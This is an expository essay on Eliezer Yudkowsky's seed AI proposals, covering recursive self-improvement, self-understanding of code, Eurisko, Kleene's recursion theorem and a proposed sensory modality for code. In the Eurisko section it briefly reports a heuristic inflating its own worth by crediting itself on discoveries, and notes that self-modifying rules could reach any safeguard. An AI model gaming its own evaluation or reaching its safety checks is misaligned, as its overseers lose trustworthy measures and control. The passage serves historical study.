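# Self-Understanding of Source Code as the Engine of Recursive Self-Improvement in Seed AI Proposals

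## What seed AI was and what it claimed about self-understanding

Seed AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would make itself more intelligent by understanding and rewriting its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, coined the term and developed the idea in a series of texts between 1998 and 2002. The AI would start well below human ability, but its programmers would build it to use whatever intelligence it had to improve its own program. The improved program would then be better at making further improvements, a loop called "recursive self-improvement". The proposal rests on the claim that the AI's understanding of its own code would drive this growth.

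### Source code, algorithms and compilers

An algorithm is a procedure with steps definite enough for a machine to follow. For example, one algorithm for finding a name in an alphabetical list starts at the top and checks each entry in turn. Another checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats this on the remaining half. In a list of a million names, the first may take a million checks, while the second takes about twenty.

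Source code is the human-readable text in which programmers write algorithms. A computer's processor cannot run this text, so a compiler translates it into machine code, long strings of numbers that stand for tiny operations such as adding two values. An optimizing compiler also removes unnecessary work. It might drop a calculation whose result is never used, or keep a value close at hand to avoid fetching it twice. It will not normally replace a slow search algorithm with a fast one. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, places the optimizing compiler at the bottom of his scale because it makes programs faster without improving how they are organized.

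A program can easily change its own source code. The code sits in a file like any other, so a running program can open the file, write an altered version, compile it and replace itself with the result. A ten-line script could do this by changing characters at random, but nearly everything it produced would be broken. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls software that can improve itself a dream of computer scientists since the field began.

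Optimizing compilers already come close to recursive self-improvement. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can run an optimizing compiler on its own source code and get a compiler that runs faster. But the faster compiler translates code exactly as the old one did, so a second pass produces the same compiler again. Seed AI was supposed to get better at improving itself, so that the next pass would yield further improvement.

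In these texts, "source code" stands for a large part of how the mind works, because Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to take a tremendous amount of original coding and architectural design (*The Plan to Singularity*, 1999). Most current AI systems are instead neural networks, which have comparatively short source code and a vast number of weights, the numbers that are set by training and hold most of what the network has learned.

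### From Good's explosion to seed AI

The idea that a machine might improve on its makers' work predates Yudkowsky. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip us, and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959. Good named the mechanism the "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the key paragraph, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argues that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than we can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

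That argument does not require the machine to examine itself. The machine designs another machine, and is already better at this than any human engineer when the process begins. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that designing such a machine would take a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, rather than of program text, and offered a theory that modified Donald Hebb's account of cell assemblies in the brain.

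Yudkowsky later paraphrased Good's idea as a sufficiently smart AI being able to rewrite itself, which leaves out two differences between Good's idea and seed AI. A seed AI redesigns itself instead of building a separate machine, and it starts below human level rather than far above it. Both differences make self-understanding more important. A machine smarter than every living engineer would presumably find some way to build a better one, but a seed AI starts out less intelligent than its own programmers, so it needs a special advantage. Yudkowsky looked for that advantage in the AI's relation to its own code.

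Seed AI came out of an argument between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Max More in an online colloquium on the Singularity, the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. More accepted that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would immediately become drastically superhuman. Yudkowsky began listing the properties of a self-improving AI that bore on the question, then decided the list should be its own page. He announced the page on 7 September 1998 in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). The page was then 210 kilobytes long and, by his own account, about half complete. One of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs".

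The plainest early statement of the claim is in the separately published reply to More, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998): "Understanding program architectures is the main requirement for rewriting your own program". Yudkowsky added that a compiler would also be needed. An AI with this understanding could write new abilities, new architectures or outright better AIs, rather than only "optimize optimizers". He therefore expected a seed AI to get stuck on architecture, as he thought had happened to Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. He also guessed that this would be the last place it got stuck, but said he did not hold the guess strongly.

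*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote and revised in 1999 and 2000, set a timetable for the idea. A new programming language, Flare, and an open-source AI framework, Aicore, would come first. These would lead to an AI able to read and optimize any program, including its own, and then to the seed AI proper. The target date was 2010, preferably 2005. Yudkowsky expected that even an AI that could read all of its own source code would reach only a superbly optimized design with perhaps a few new tricks, not runaway growth. Self-reference was necessary, but the process also needed "a fundamental spark of creativity", so the ability to parse every line of its own program did not yet give an AI the kind of understanding that recursive self-improvement required.

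Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list post of 24 November. *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced a new version of the 1998 document on 18 May. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky added a note to the *Plan* declaring much of it obsolete, because a better understanding of seed AI might let a private team do in three stages what he had earlier wanted a whole industry for. "General Intelligence and Seed AI" followed in 2001 and served as the background theory for *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length treatment of how to make such a system benevolent. Its default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent.

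*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* has the most guarded version of the argument. It dates from 2002 but was first printed in 2007, as a chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin.

### The 2002 definition and its caveat

In that paper, the term covers any AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The 1999 post had described a seed AI as one that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would then use its new intelligence to redesign itself again, repeating the process until it hit the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice Yudkowsky wrote for the Foresight Institute, also describes a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

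A program that does not yet understand its own code is not a seed AI under the 1999 wording, but it can still count as one under the 2002 wording if its makers designed it to gain that understanding. The later wording better fits the planned course of development, since the AI was always supposed to begin in a primitive state.

Yudkowsky cautioned that seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because a system can begin in a primitive state but not with nothing. The approach helps only once the system has some intelligence to apply. Its parts must work together as some sort of mind before that mind can work on them. Without significant intelligence, the would-be seed AI never gets beyond the level of an optimizing compiler. On this view, recursive self-improvement is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve ...".

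Yudkowsky seems to have meant it as a practical matter too. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (February 2002), he guessed that 80 percent of the work of building a seed AI would be building general intelligence, 10 percent making it self-improving, and 10 percent making it Friendly, his word for reliably benevolent. The project's first two goals in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) involve no self-rewriting. The first was for the parts to work in isolation, and the second was for them to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had choreographed in advance.

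Most of the 2002 paper likewise describes the general intelligence that has to come first. It divides this intelligence into five levels of organization, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky writes that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell, because the complexity that matters is at the higher levels. To understand its own source code in the relevant sense, an AI would have to see what the code was for at those levels.

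He did allow that a process with no general intelligence might in theory bootstrap itself all the way, since evolution had done so. But he thought general cognition was the better strategy, and he could not see how to place such an unthinking system within a human moral frame of reference.

The community wiki on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, later described a seed AI as one that recursively rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". This leaves out the programmers, who in Yudkowsky's account do nearly all of the early work. A version of the entry on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, is faithful to the original descriptions. It puts understanding one's own source code first among a seed AI's abilities, and defines this as understanding the code's purpose, syntax and architecture.

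### The argument in five premises

The steps of the argument are spread across Part III of the 2002 paper, with pieces in the earlier texts. In order, they are as follows.

1. **The AI's design is open to it.** Humans can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and they cannot observe how they form a memory or steer their attention. Programmers can build an AI with access to its own code and to its own internal processes, so that it can observe both and act on them.

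2. **The AI can come to understand that design.** Yudkowsky's term for what it needs is holonic understanding: a grasp of how each part serves the larger whole, from single instructions up to the purpose of the system. The AI would acquire this by degrees, small parts first.

3. **It can become a better programmer than its general intelligence would suggest.** Humans have no natural sense for code, and Yudkowsky proposed to give the AI one, a "codic modality" that would perceive the structure of programs as the visual system perceives shapes. The AI would also be immune to boredom, and could take long sequences of simple steps far faster than a human can.

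4. **Programmers can carry it through the early stages.** A young seed AI could improve only small components, against clear measures of success that its makers supply. The joint process would be one "entirely dominated by the human programmers", and the AI's share would grow from there.

5. **Past some point, each gain makes the next one possible.** By the time the AI has used up the improvements it can see, those improvements have made it intelligent enough to see new ones, and progress no longer depends on the programmers. Yudkowsky calls this open-ended self-improvement, and did not claim to know where the point lies.

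The conclusion is that comprehension of its own design drives the AI's growth.

The conclusion names comprehension in particular because the AI's understanding of itself grows with each round of improvement. Yudkowsky held that a weaker AI understands less of any complex system and can understand only smaller parts of itself. A gain in intelligence therefore enlarges the portion of the design that the AI can usefully change. Changes to that larger portion can bring a larger gain, which brings more of the design within reach. Access to the code, the first premise, stays the same throughout because the file is equally accessible at any level of intelligence, and the programmers' help matters less over time.

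In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky also allowed that raw computing power might shape an AI's path as much as all the complexities of its architecture, and the 2002 paper lists the ability to absorb new hardware among an AI's advantages over a human. But a faster machine only runs the same design faster, so someone still has to work out what to change in it. In a seed AI, that job passes step by step from the programmers to the program.

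## What it means for a program to understand its own code

All five premises depend on the word "understand", which covers four abilities that can exist separately. The faster of the two name searches, which repeatedly halves the alphabetical list, illustrates all four. Another program can store a copy of the search's code, as a disk does. It can transform the code, as a compiler does. It can predict what the code will return for a given name, and after how many checks. Or it can know what each part is for. In this case, the halving makes the search fast, and it works only because other code in the same program keeps the list in order.

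Running a program predicts its output perfectly and requires no knowledge of its purpose. A manager may know what every part of a system is for and still be unable to predict any of its outputs. Improving the code, however, requires knowing what its parts are for. For example, a search that relies on a list of names being in alphabetical order will begin to miss people if another part of the program starts adding new names at the bottom. The code to repair may be the part that adds names, but nothing in the text of the search indicates this.

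A seed AI would automatically have a copy of its own code, and compilers had been transforming code for decades. The proposal required an AI that could also predict how its code would work and knew what the code was for.

### Degrees of binding, and when an AI may say "I"

The 2002 paper has a general scale for how tightly a mind's model fits the thing it models. Yudkowsky calls this fit a "binding" and grades it by what the model lets the mind do.

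- **Sensory:** the contents of the model correspond to features of the thing. This is the weakest grade, because the correspondence may exist only in the head of the programmer who labeled the data.
- **Predictive:** the model correctly foretells what will happen.
- **Decisive:** the mind can predict the effects of several available actions and pick the best.
- **Manipulative:** the mind can start from a result it wants and invent a series of actions that leads there.

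For code, manipulating is much harder than deciding. A program can try out ten suggested edits and keep the best one. But there are more than 10^39 ways to write a twenty-character line with the 95 printable characters on a keyboard, and no machine can try them all. To write a useful new line, a mind has to reason backward from what the line should achieve.

Yudkowsky applies the scale to self-knowledge through an imaginary AI named Aisa. Programmers can easily put a data structure labeled "Aisa" into the system, but the label doesn't show that the system has self-knowledge. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had criticized programs for giving their parts suggestive names when a meaningless one like "G0025" would work just as well.

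Suppose, though, that Aisa can detect when it applies one of its heuristics. It notices when it tends to use the heuristic and what results follow, and learns to predict both. It then observes that giving more computing power to one of its internal processes produces a useful kind of thought, and starts doing this whenever such thoughts would help. Aisa's model of itself now has a manipulative binding, and Yudkowsky would let it say "Aisa is using heuristic X".

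An AI needs something more to say "I". Yudkowsky quotes from memory Lenat's remark that Cyc, Lenat's project after Eurisko, knows that there is a thing called Cyc but does not know that it is Cyc. Yudkowsky answers that Aisa may say "I" once modeling itself works differently from modeling another AI that happens to look the same. Planning is one such difference, because Aisa can *plan* its own use of heuristic X but can only predict that a similar AI named Aileen will use it. If a plan has steps A, B and C, and A is useless alone, Aisa should take step A only if it expects to go on to B and C, and whether it does depends on its own later decisions. Yudkowsky explicitly does not offer this as a test of consciousness or moral personhood.

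Aisa doesn't need to know its source code to do any of this. It models its own rules and processes, much as people plan around their habits without knowing anything about neurons. A seed AI's self-model would have to include its source code. Rewriting that code would also weaken the assumption behind Aisa's plans, because the AI that carried out step C would not be quite the same as the one that chose step A.

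### Holonic understanding and its four epochs

Yudkowsky took the word "holonic" from the writer Arthur Koestler. It describes something that is both a whole made of parts and a part of a larger whole. To design a bicycle, for example, a mind has to get from "good transport" to "fast propulsion", then to pushing on the ground, then to a wheel, and finally to spokes and tires that it can specify. Each item serves the one before it. A mind understands a program holonically if it can trace such a chain through the program in either direction.

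Yudkowsky divides the growth of this ability into four "epochs":

1. The AI can change code only in ways that leave the algorithm the same. This is the level of an optimizing compiler, and he does not count it as understanding in any real sense.
2. The AI can change algorithms in ways that fit simple beliefs about what the code is for.
3. The AI can connect simple measures of mental usefulness, such as how fast it retrieves a concept and how useful that concept turns out to be, to the specific algorithms responsible. It could then, in theory, invent and test new algorithms.
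4. The AI has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system. It can draw a continuous line from that concept, through what it observes of its own thinking, down to source code and stored data. It could invent a new process that contributes to intelligence and fit it into the system.

He adds, about the last two, that a program that can invent an algorithm will not necessarily invent a better one than the programmers already have.

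His example for the second epoch is the stack, a store of items in which the last item added is the first removed. The undo button in a text editor needs one because it must reverse the latest change first. A stack's two operations are "push", which puts an item on top, and "pop", which takes the top item off.

A programmer can build a stack as an array, a row of numbered memory cells, with a counter that holds the number of the top cell. To push an item, the program adds one to the counter and writes the item into the cell with that number. To pop, it reads the top cell and subtracts one from the counter. The programmer can instead use a linked list, where the items may sit anywhere in memory and each is stored with the address of the item beneath it. To push, the program stores the new item with the address of the old top and records the new item as the top. To pop, it reads the top item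 and follows the address to the next.

A stack can be written with an array or a linked list. The two versions share almost no code, since one does arithmetic on a counter and the other follows addresses, but both follow the same rule. If you push an item and then pop, you get that item back, and the stack is as it was before. An optimizing compiler will normally just speed up whichever version it receives, while an AI that knew the rule could choose between them. An array is compact and fast, but when it fills up, the program may have to copy everything into a bigger one. A linked list grows one item at a time but has to store an extra address with each item.

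Even in this small case, the AI would also need to know how the rest of the program uses the stack. If a function elsewhere reads the third item down by its cell number, replacing the array with a linked list will break that function, even though both versions obey the rule. Yudkowsky thought this was beyond the AI of 2002, at least if the AI had to work it out on its own. Today's language models can explain it on request.

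The later epochs are much harder because the code's purpose is harder to state. One sentence can say what a stack must do, and a program can at least measure retrieval speed. Nobody has a comparable rule for intelligence. An AI in the fourth epoch would need a theory of what makes a mind intelligent.

### Eurisko, a program that edited its own rules

The program Eurisko could already rewrite itself to some extent. Yudkowsky admired its "self-modifying decomposable heuristics" and complained that the AI field had treated the program as a failed hypothesis instead of reusing its design.

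A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers a search toward promising options. *The Nature of Heuristics* calls heuristics "compiled hindsight". Lenat's earlier program AM had used them to explore mathematics, but it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the areas it opened up. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes his attempt to fix this by making heuristics another subject for the program to explore.

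Eurisko stored every concept as a "unit", a record with labeled slots, including ones for the concept's definition, its creator and its estimated worth on a scale from 0 to 1000. Each heuristic was also a unit, so heuristics could examine and change other heuristics. In one run, a heuristic labeled H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record, so Eurisko replaced an AND with an OR in H12's conditions. The new version flagged itself as potentially relevant far more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

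Eurisko's most famous success was in a Traveller war game, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 units that he added by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and learned from the differences between winners and losers. Most human players brought about 20 huge ships with enormous guns to the 1981 national tournament. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with large numbers of small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed 5, and by the fifth exchange the enemy had none left. Eurisko won the tournament, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

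Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computer time on the game, and about every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, removing heuristics he judged invalid and rewarding those he liked. He told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand, so his contribution was not expertise in it. He also acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules rather than insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

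The results on Eurisko's own code bear more directly on seed AI, and they were much weaker. Lenat wrote units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, a version of the programming language LISP, and for about half of Eurisko's own functions. Two of the Interlisp functions test for equality: EQUAL checks whether two things have the same contents, while EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory, which is quicker. Eurisko inferred from examples that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. A general heuristic recommended faster substitutes wherever possible, so Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ throughout its own code. Lenat reports that this occasionally improved the code, but that most of the replacements were "downright bugs". Two separate lists with the same entries pass EQUAL but fail EQ, so whether a replacement is safe depends on what the comparison is for.

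Lenat had also represented the program's main control loop as units, so that Eurisko could rewrite it. Every attempt produced bugs, which he blamed on the program's poor mastery of programming and of models of learning. Another early heuristic rose to nearly the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. It took Lenat a while to find the cause. Because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, they could reach any safeguard he might add, so he put a small core of code off limits.

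### Why small edits work in one representation and fail in another

Lenat's explanation of these results is probably Eurisko's most useful contribution to the debate about seed AI. AM made small edits to LISP code and checked whether each result was interesting. For instance, it defined a "set of sets" with a two-line test that checked whether something was a set and whether every member of it was also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM did not need to understand the edit, because LISP and mathematics are so closely related that a short piece of LISP often defines a useful mathematical idea, and a small change to it often defines another. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of edits stopped producing much of value.

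Heuristics were worse from the start. Lenat first wrote each one as two blocks of code, an IF and a THEN. Many of these blocks ran to more than a page, and editing them almost always produced useless rules. Over six years, he broke the blocks up into dozens of specialized slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. A slot for defining new concepts, for example, held only code that created concepts, in a known format and with a known typical running time. With pieces this small and predictable, the old editing operations began to produce valid heuristics.

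How likely a small change to code is to help thus depends heavily on how the code is written. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown drew the same lesson about the importance of representation, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in what such programs discover. In Eurisko, much of it resided in the slots, which already sorted the code by purpose. An edit within a slot would therefore usually fit that purpose, even though Eurisko had not worked it out. Lenat did most of the early sorting, but Eurisko later defined some slots too.

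This also suggests why Eurisko stalled. On average it needed a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, so it could keep going only if its representation kept growing. Designing a good representation is harder than editing rules within one, and is close to what Yudkowsky meant when he guessed that Eurisko had got stuck on architecture.

The diagnosis fits the record but has had little testing. In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic and was describing difficulties rather than a final halt. He also admitted that his argument was circular, because he used his criteria for success to explain the same runs he had drawn them from. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) observed that the super-mathematicians AM seemed to promise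 had never appeared, but credited Lenat with trying to explain why. As for Eurisko, the LessWrong post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that Lenat had never released the source code and that, as far as the poster knew, no one had confirmed the results.

### Can a mind understand something as complex as itself?

Eurisko fell well short of understanding itself, but that could be because it was a weak program. A more general objection is that no mind could understand itself. According to this argument, a mind must contain a model of anything it understands. A complete model of itself would be as complex as the whole mind, leaving no room for whatever does the understanding. A smarter mind would have the same problem because it would be more complex and need a larger model.

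If this were right, it should also be impossible for a program to contain its own full text, since the text would have to contain a copy of the text, and so on forever. But programmers write such programs for fun, and call them quines. The trick works in English too:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

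Anyone who follows this instruction will print the whole instruction. There is no regress because the phrase is used twice, once as a command and once as the text the command acts on.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a far more general result in 1938, now known as his recursion theorem. Let G be any program that takes two inputs, a program text *x* and some data *y*. The theorem says that there is a program E such that, for every *y*,

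E(*y*) = G(E, *y*),

where the E on the right is E's own text. The proof is short. For any program text *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the text of a program that takes *y* and runs *x* on the pair (*x*, *y*). Getting from *x* to *d*(*x*) is simple text editing. Now let P be the program that takes (*x*, *y*) and computes G(*d*(*x*), *y*), and let E be *d*(P). By definition, E given *y* runs P on (P, *y*). That computes G(*d*(P), *y*), and *d*(P) is E.

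If a program can do something with program texts in general, some program can do the same with its own text, so self-reference is not in itself an obstacle. Such a program can count its own lines, run itself one step at a time, or find a slow passage in its code and write a faster one.

But the same theorem limits how well a program can predict programs. Suppose some program H could always tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would answer yes or no. Let G be the program that runs H to predict program *x*'s answer on input *y* and then gives the opposite answer. By Kleene's theorem, some program E does this with its own text as *x*, so E answers yes exactly when H predicts no. H therefore cannot exist. (Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a closely related result about proof.) A seed AI could not have a method that correctly predicts every program it might turn itself into.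 Human programmers have no such general method either, and a seed AI could still make good predictions about particular programs, especially those it had written to be predictable.

Kleene's theorem shows that a program can have its own text and compute with it, which does not answer the objection about understanding. The better answer is that a mind does not need to understand all of itself at once. Someone who knows the push-and-pop rule can forget about counters and addresses while working on the rest of the editor. When engineers can understand a large program, it is because they can study one part in detail and rely on short summaries of the others. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to work this way, and denied that self-understanding would be a special problem, different from understanding any other complex system.

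He also argued that if human programmers can build an AI and improve it until it roughly matches them, they have solved the problem of improving its code up to that point. It would be strange if an AI as capable as they are could never learn to do the same job. This argument is persuasive if the programmers understood what they built, as he assumed they would. It is much less persuasive for a system whose abilities lie in weights that no one wrote by hand.

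Working part by part also depends on the design having parts that one can understand separately. Yudkowsky's theory makes this doubtful, since he described intelligence as a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems and asked only for code as modular as such a system allows. When parts depend more on each other, a short summary of one part leaves out more, and a local change that looks sensible is more likely to do damage elsewhere, as Eurisko's EQ swaps did.

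Each improvement may make the AI better at understanding designs, but it may also make its own design harder to understand. For the loop to continue, the AI's understanding has to keep up with the growing difficulty of its design. Kleene's theorem is not relevant to whether it will, and an engineer's success with other large programs is only weak evidence, because those programs do not get more complicated as a result of the engineer getting smarter.

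## A sensory modality for code

Yudkowsky proposed to make code easier for a weak AI to understand by giving it a sensory modality for code, a whole system of perception like sight or hearing. He called this the codic modality, or codic cortex. It would spare the AI much of the reasoning, just as the human visual system separates a cup from the table it sits on before a person starts thinking about it. He likened human programmers, who lack such a modality, to blind painters.

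### Marr's layers and "2.5D code"

Yudkowsky modeled this sensory modality on the account of vision that the British neuroscientist David Marr gave in his posthumous book *Vision* (1982). Marr treated seeing as a computation in stages. The first stage takes an image, which is a grid of brightness values, and finds the places where brightness changes sharply. In the row 20, 20, 21, 90, 91, 90, for example, the jump of 69 from 21 to 90 marks an edge. Marr called the resulting map of edges, bars and blobs the primal sketch.

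The next stage uses this map and other clues, such as shading and the slight difference between the two eyes' views, to estimate how far away each surface is and which way it faces. Marr called the result the 2½-D sketch. It is not fully three-dimensional because it covers only the surfaces the viewer can see. The final stage builds a 3-D model that stays the same as the viewer moves around the object.

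Yudkowsky took from Marr the idea that definite layers lie between pixels and objects, and that programmers can write them. In his 1998 document on seed AI, he called such built-in systems "domdules", his contraction of "domain modules". In June 1999 a reader asked whether the AI would start in a simple simulated world or with full human-style vision. Yudkowsky replied that an AI was already native to code, a richer environment than any human had seen, and that "what we need is not 2.5D vision; we need 2.5D code".

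He did not explain this phrase. Marr's 2½-D sketch describes surfaces before the mind has identified any objects, so the equivalent for a program would presumably describe what its parts do before the mind knows what they are for. It might record that a certain loop always ends, that it visits every item in a list once, and that nothing outside the loop uses its results.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, contrasted an AI that has a codic cortex with people reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe. People go through the code line by line and build up an argument that the program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, they soon lose track of the code itself and reason from what they remember each part is supposed to do. The AI would take in all the code and its features at once, up to the limits of its working memory.

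In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky explains that evolution gave the human visual cortex circuits that make sense of an image, while each person learns the category "butterfly" from the butterflies they see. Similarly, the codic cortex would not have a built-in concept of tic-tac-toe. The programmers of a seed AI would write the modality first, then train the AI's concepts, and finally teach it to think with those concepts.

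### Detecting features and imagining them

A feature detector determines whether a pattern is present in simple information. Each layer of detectors works on the output of the layer below, combining edges into outlines and outlines into shapes. Yudkowsky's theory also requires "feature controllers", which start from a high-level feature and fill in lower-level details that would produce it. This lets a mind imagine the things it can perceive.

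To illustrate this, he asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with rounded edges. He guessed that the flat triangle had conflicted with the solid bulb and become a pyramid, and that the pyramid's sharp edges had then become smooth because he knew that sharp glass cuts people. On this account, the mind settles conflicts at the higher layers before it fills in the finer details.

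Some biological evidence supports feature controllers. A cat has roughly a million nerve fibers running from a relay station deep in the brain to the visual cortex, and about ten million running back. Brain scans show that imagining a picture activates the primary visual cortex. Yudkowsky acknowledged, however, that his theory depended on feature controllers, which were only consistent with the neuroscience.

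For code, controllers would let an AI start from an idea such as "a loop that stops at the first negative number" and arrive at instructions that do this. The difficulty is that detectors throw information away, since countless different loops stop at the first negative number. Call the detector D and the controller C. For any feature *v* that some program has, the controller must find a program with that feature:

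D(C(*v*)) = *v*.

If a detector D finds a feature in program *p*, the controller's output C(D(*p*)) will usually be a different program with the same feature, because D discards the details that made *p* distinctive. The controller has to supply the missing details itself. If there are many thin layers between a program's purpose and its text, it can do this a little at a time. Going straight from purpose to text would mean searching the whole space of programs.

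Although the codic cortex would have controllers, Yudkowsky insisted that it would perceive code rather than write it, just as the visual cortex does not design skyscrapers. The rest of the mind would decide what to imagine.

The layers would also have to be "smooth", which roughly means that small changes at one level should have small effects at the next. This is much harder to achieve with code than with images, because one wrong character may crash a program, while one wrong pixel doesn't visibly change a photograph. Yudkowsky called a modality for code a "very challenging" task for this reason. He told Ben Goertzel, an editor of the book in which the 2002 paper appeared, that web pages would be a poor environment for a young AI because no modality can work unless its environment already has a suitable structure. The same condition applies to code. He also suggested that a modality can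 supply some smoothness, because it can measure the distance between two things by their features instead of their raw data. Two programs with no text in common could then be close to each other.

### The lesson of color constancy

This leaves the question of which features to extract. Yudkowsky's answer came from work by the psychologist Roger Shepard on why people see colors as they do. At each wavelength λ, the light that reaches the eye from a surface is

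I(λ) = L(λ) × R(λ),

where L is the light falling on the surface and R is the fraction that the surface reflects. The eye receives only the product, so a reddish object in bluish light can look to the receptors just like a bluish object in reddish light. Yet people see a lemon as yellow both at noon and at sunset. This ability is called color constancy.

Shepard proposed that the human eye has three kinds of color receptor because natural light varies in three independent ways. An earlier study had measured natural light under 622 conditions of weather and time of day, and nearly all the variation ran from light to dark, from yellow to blue, or from red to green. Three kinds of receptor are just enough to compensate for these changes, so that a surface looks the same on two occasions. They are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because the reflectance of those surfaces varies in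 about five to seven independent ways. Most mammals have only two kinds of receptor and live under the same light, so Shepard's explanation may be incomplete, but the lesson for design does not depend on it.

Yudkowsky concluded that a modality should track invariants, which stay the same when appearances change, and not just regularities. Programmers often name a loop's counter "i", but this regularity doesn't help in recognizing an algorithm, because renaming the counter doesn't change the algorithm. A modality for code would recognize what a program does despite changes in names and layout, as vision recognizes a surface despite changes in lighting.

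### Billiard balls, Go and code

The 2002 paper suggests three modalities for a very early AI, in increasing order of difficulty. The first would perceive billiard balls moving by Newton's laws, the second a 100-by-100 Go board (a standard board is 19 by 19), and the third some form of interpreted code. An interpreter carries out a program's instructions without compiling them first, which makes each step easy to observe.

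In all three cases, the AI would receive exact data about its small world. Much of human visual processing goes into reconstructing solid objects from the light they reflect, but a billiards modality could read each ball's position directly. Yudkowsky recommended this shortcut because it saved a great deal of work and he suspected that little would be lost, though he called it dangerous because it departed so far from biology. All the difficulty would then lie in recognizing features. A Go modality, for example, might have to recognize a scattered set of stones as one surrounded group.

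This was a change from 1999, when he said that an AI did not need an artificial environment because it already had code. By 2002, code had become the hardest of the three. Dale Johnstone, who took part in the same online discussions, recalled in 2001 that he had argued for a visual cortex over a codic one because human programmers would find it easier to debug.

### The Fibonacci test

Yudkowsky gave one concrete test for a codic modality. It should perceive a recursive program for the Fibonacci sequence and an iterative one as "the same piece of code". The sequence begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. He did not print the programs, but in the language Python they could look like this:

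```python
def fib_recursive(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib_recursive(n - 1) + fib_recursive(n - 2)

def fib_iterative(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The first program is recursive, meaning it calls itself. To find the fifth number, it computes the fourth and the third, each of which requires earlier ones, until it reaches 0 or 1. The second program keeps two neighboring numbers, *a* and *b*, and moves them one place along the sequence on each pass through the loop.

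The programs look quite different, so a modality would have to find what they share beneath the text. One way is to diagram which values each program computes from which others. For *n* = 5, the recursive program makes 15 calls, which form a tree, but many of them repeat the same work. If the modality merges calls with the same input, only six values remain, and each one after the first two is the sum of the two before it.

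The loop yields the same diagram. If F(*k*) is the Fibonacci number at position *k*, counting from zero, then *a* starts as F(0) and *b* as F(1). Each pass changes *a* from F(*k*) to F(*k* + 1), and *b* from F(*k* + 1) to F(*k*) + F(*k* + 1), which is F(*k* + 2). So after *n* passes, *a* is F(*n*). The last pass also computes one value that the program never uses, and the two diagrams match once the modality drops it.

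Other features would still tell the programs apart:

| Feature | Recursive program | Iterative program |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for each new number | Sum of the previous two | Sum of the previous two |
| Result for *n* = 30 | 832,040 | 832,040 |
| Work for *n* = 30 | 2,692,537 calls | 30 passes |
| Most memory used for *n* = 30 | 30 unfinished calls | Two numbers and a counter |
| Result for *n* = −3 | −3 | 0 |

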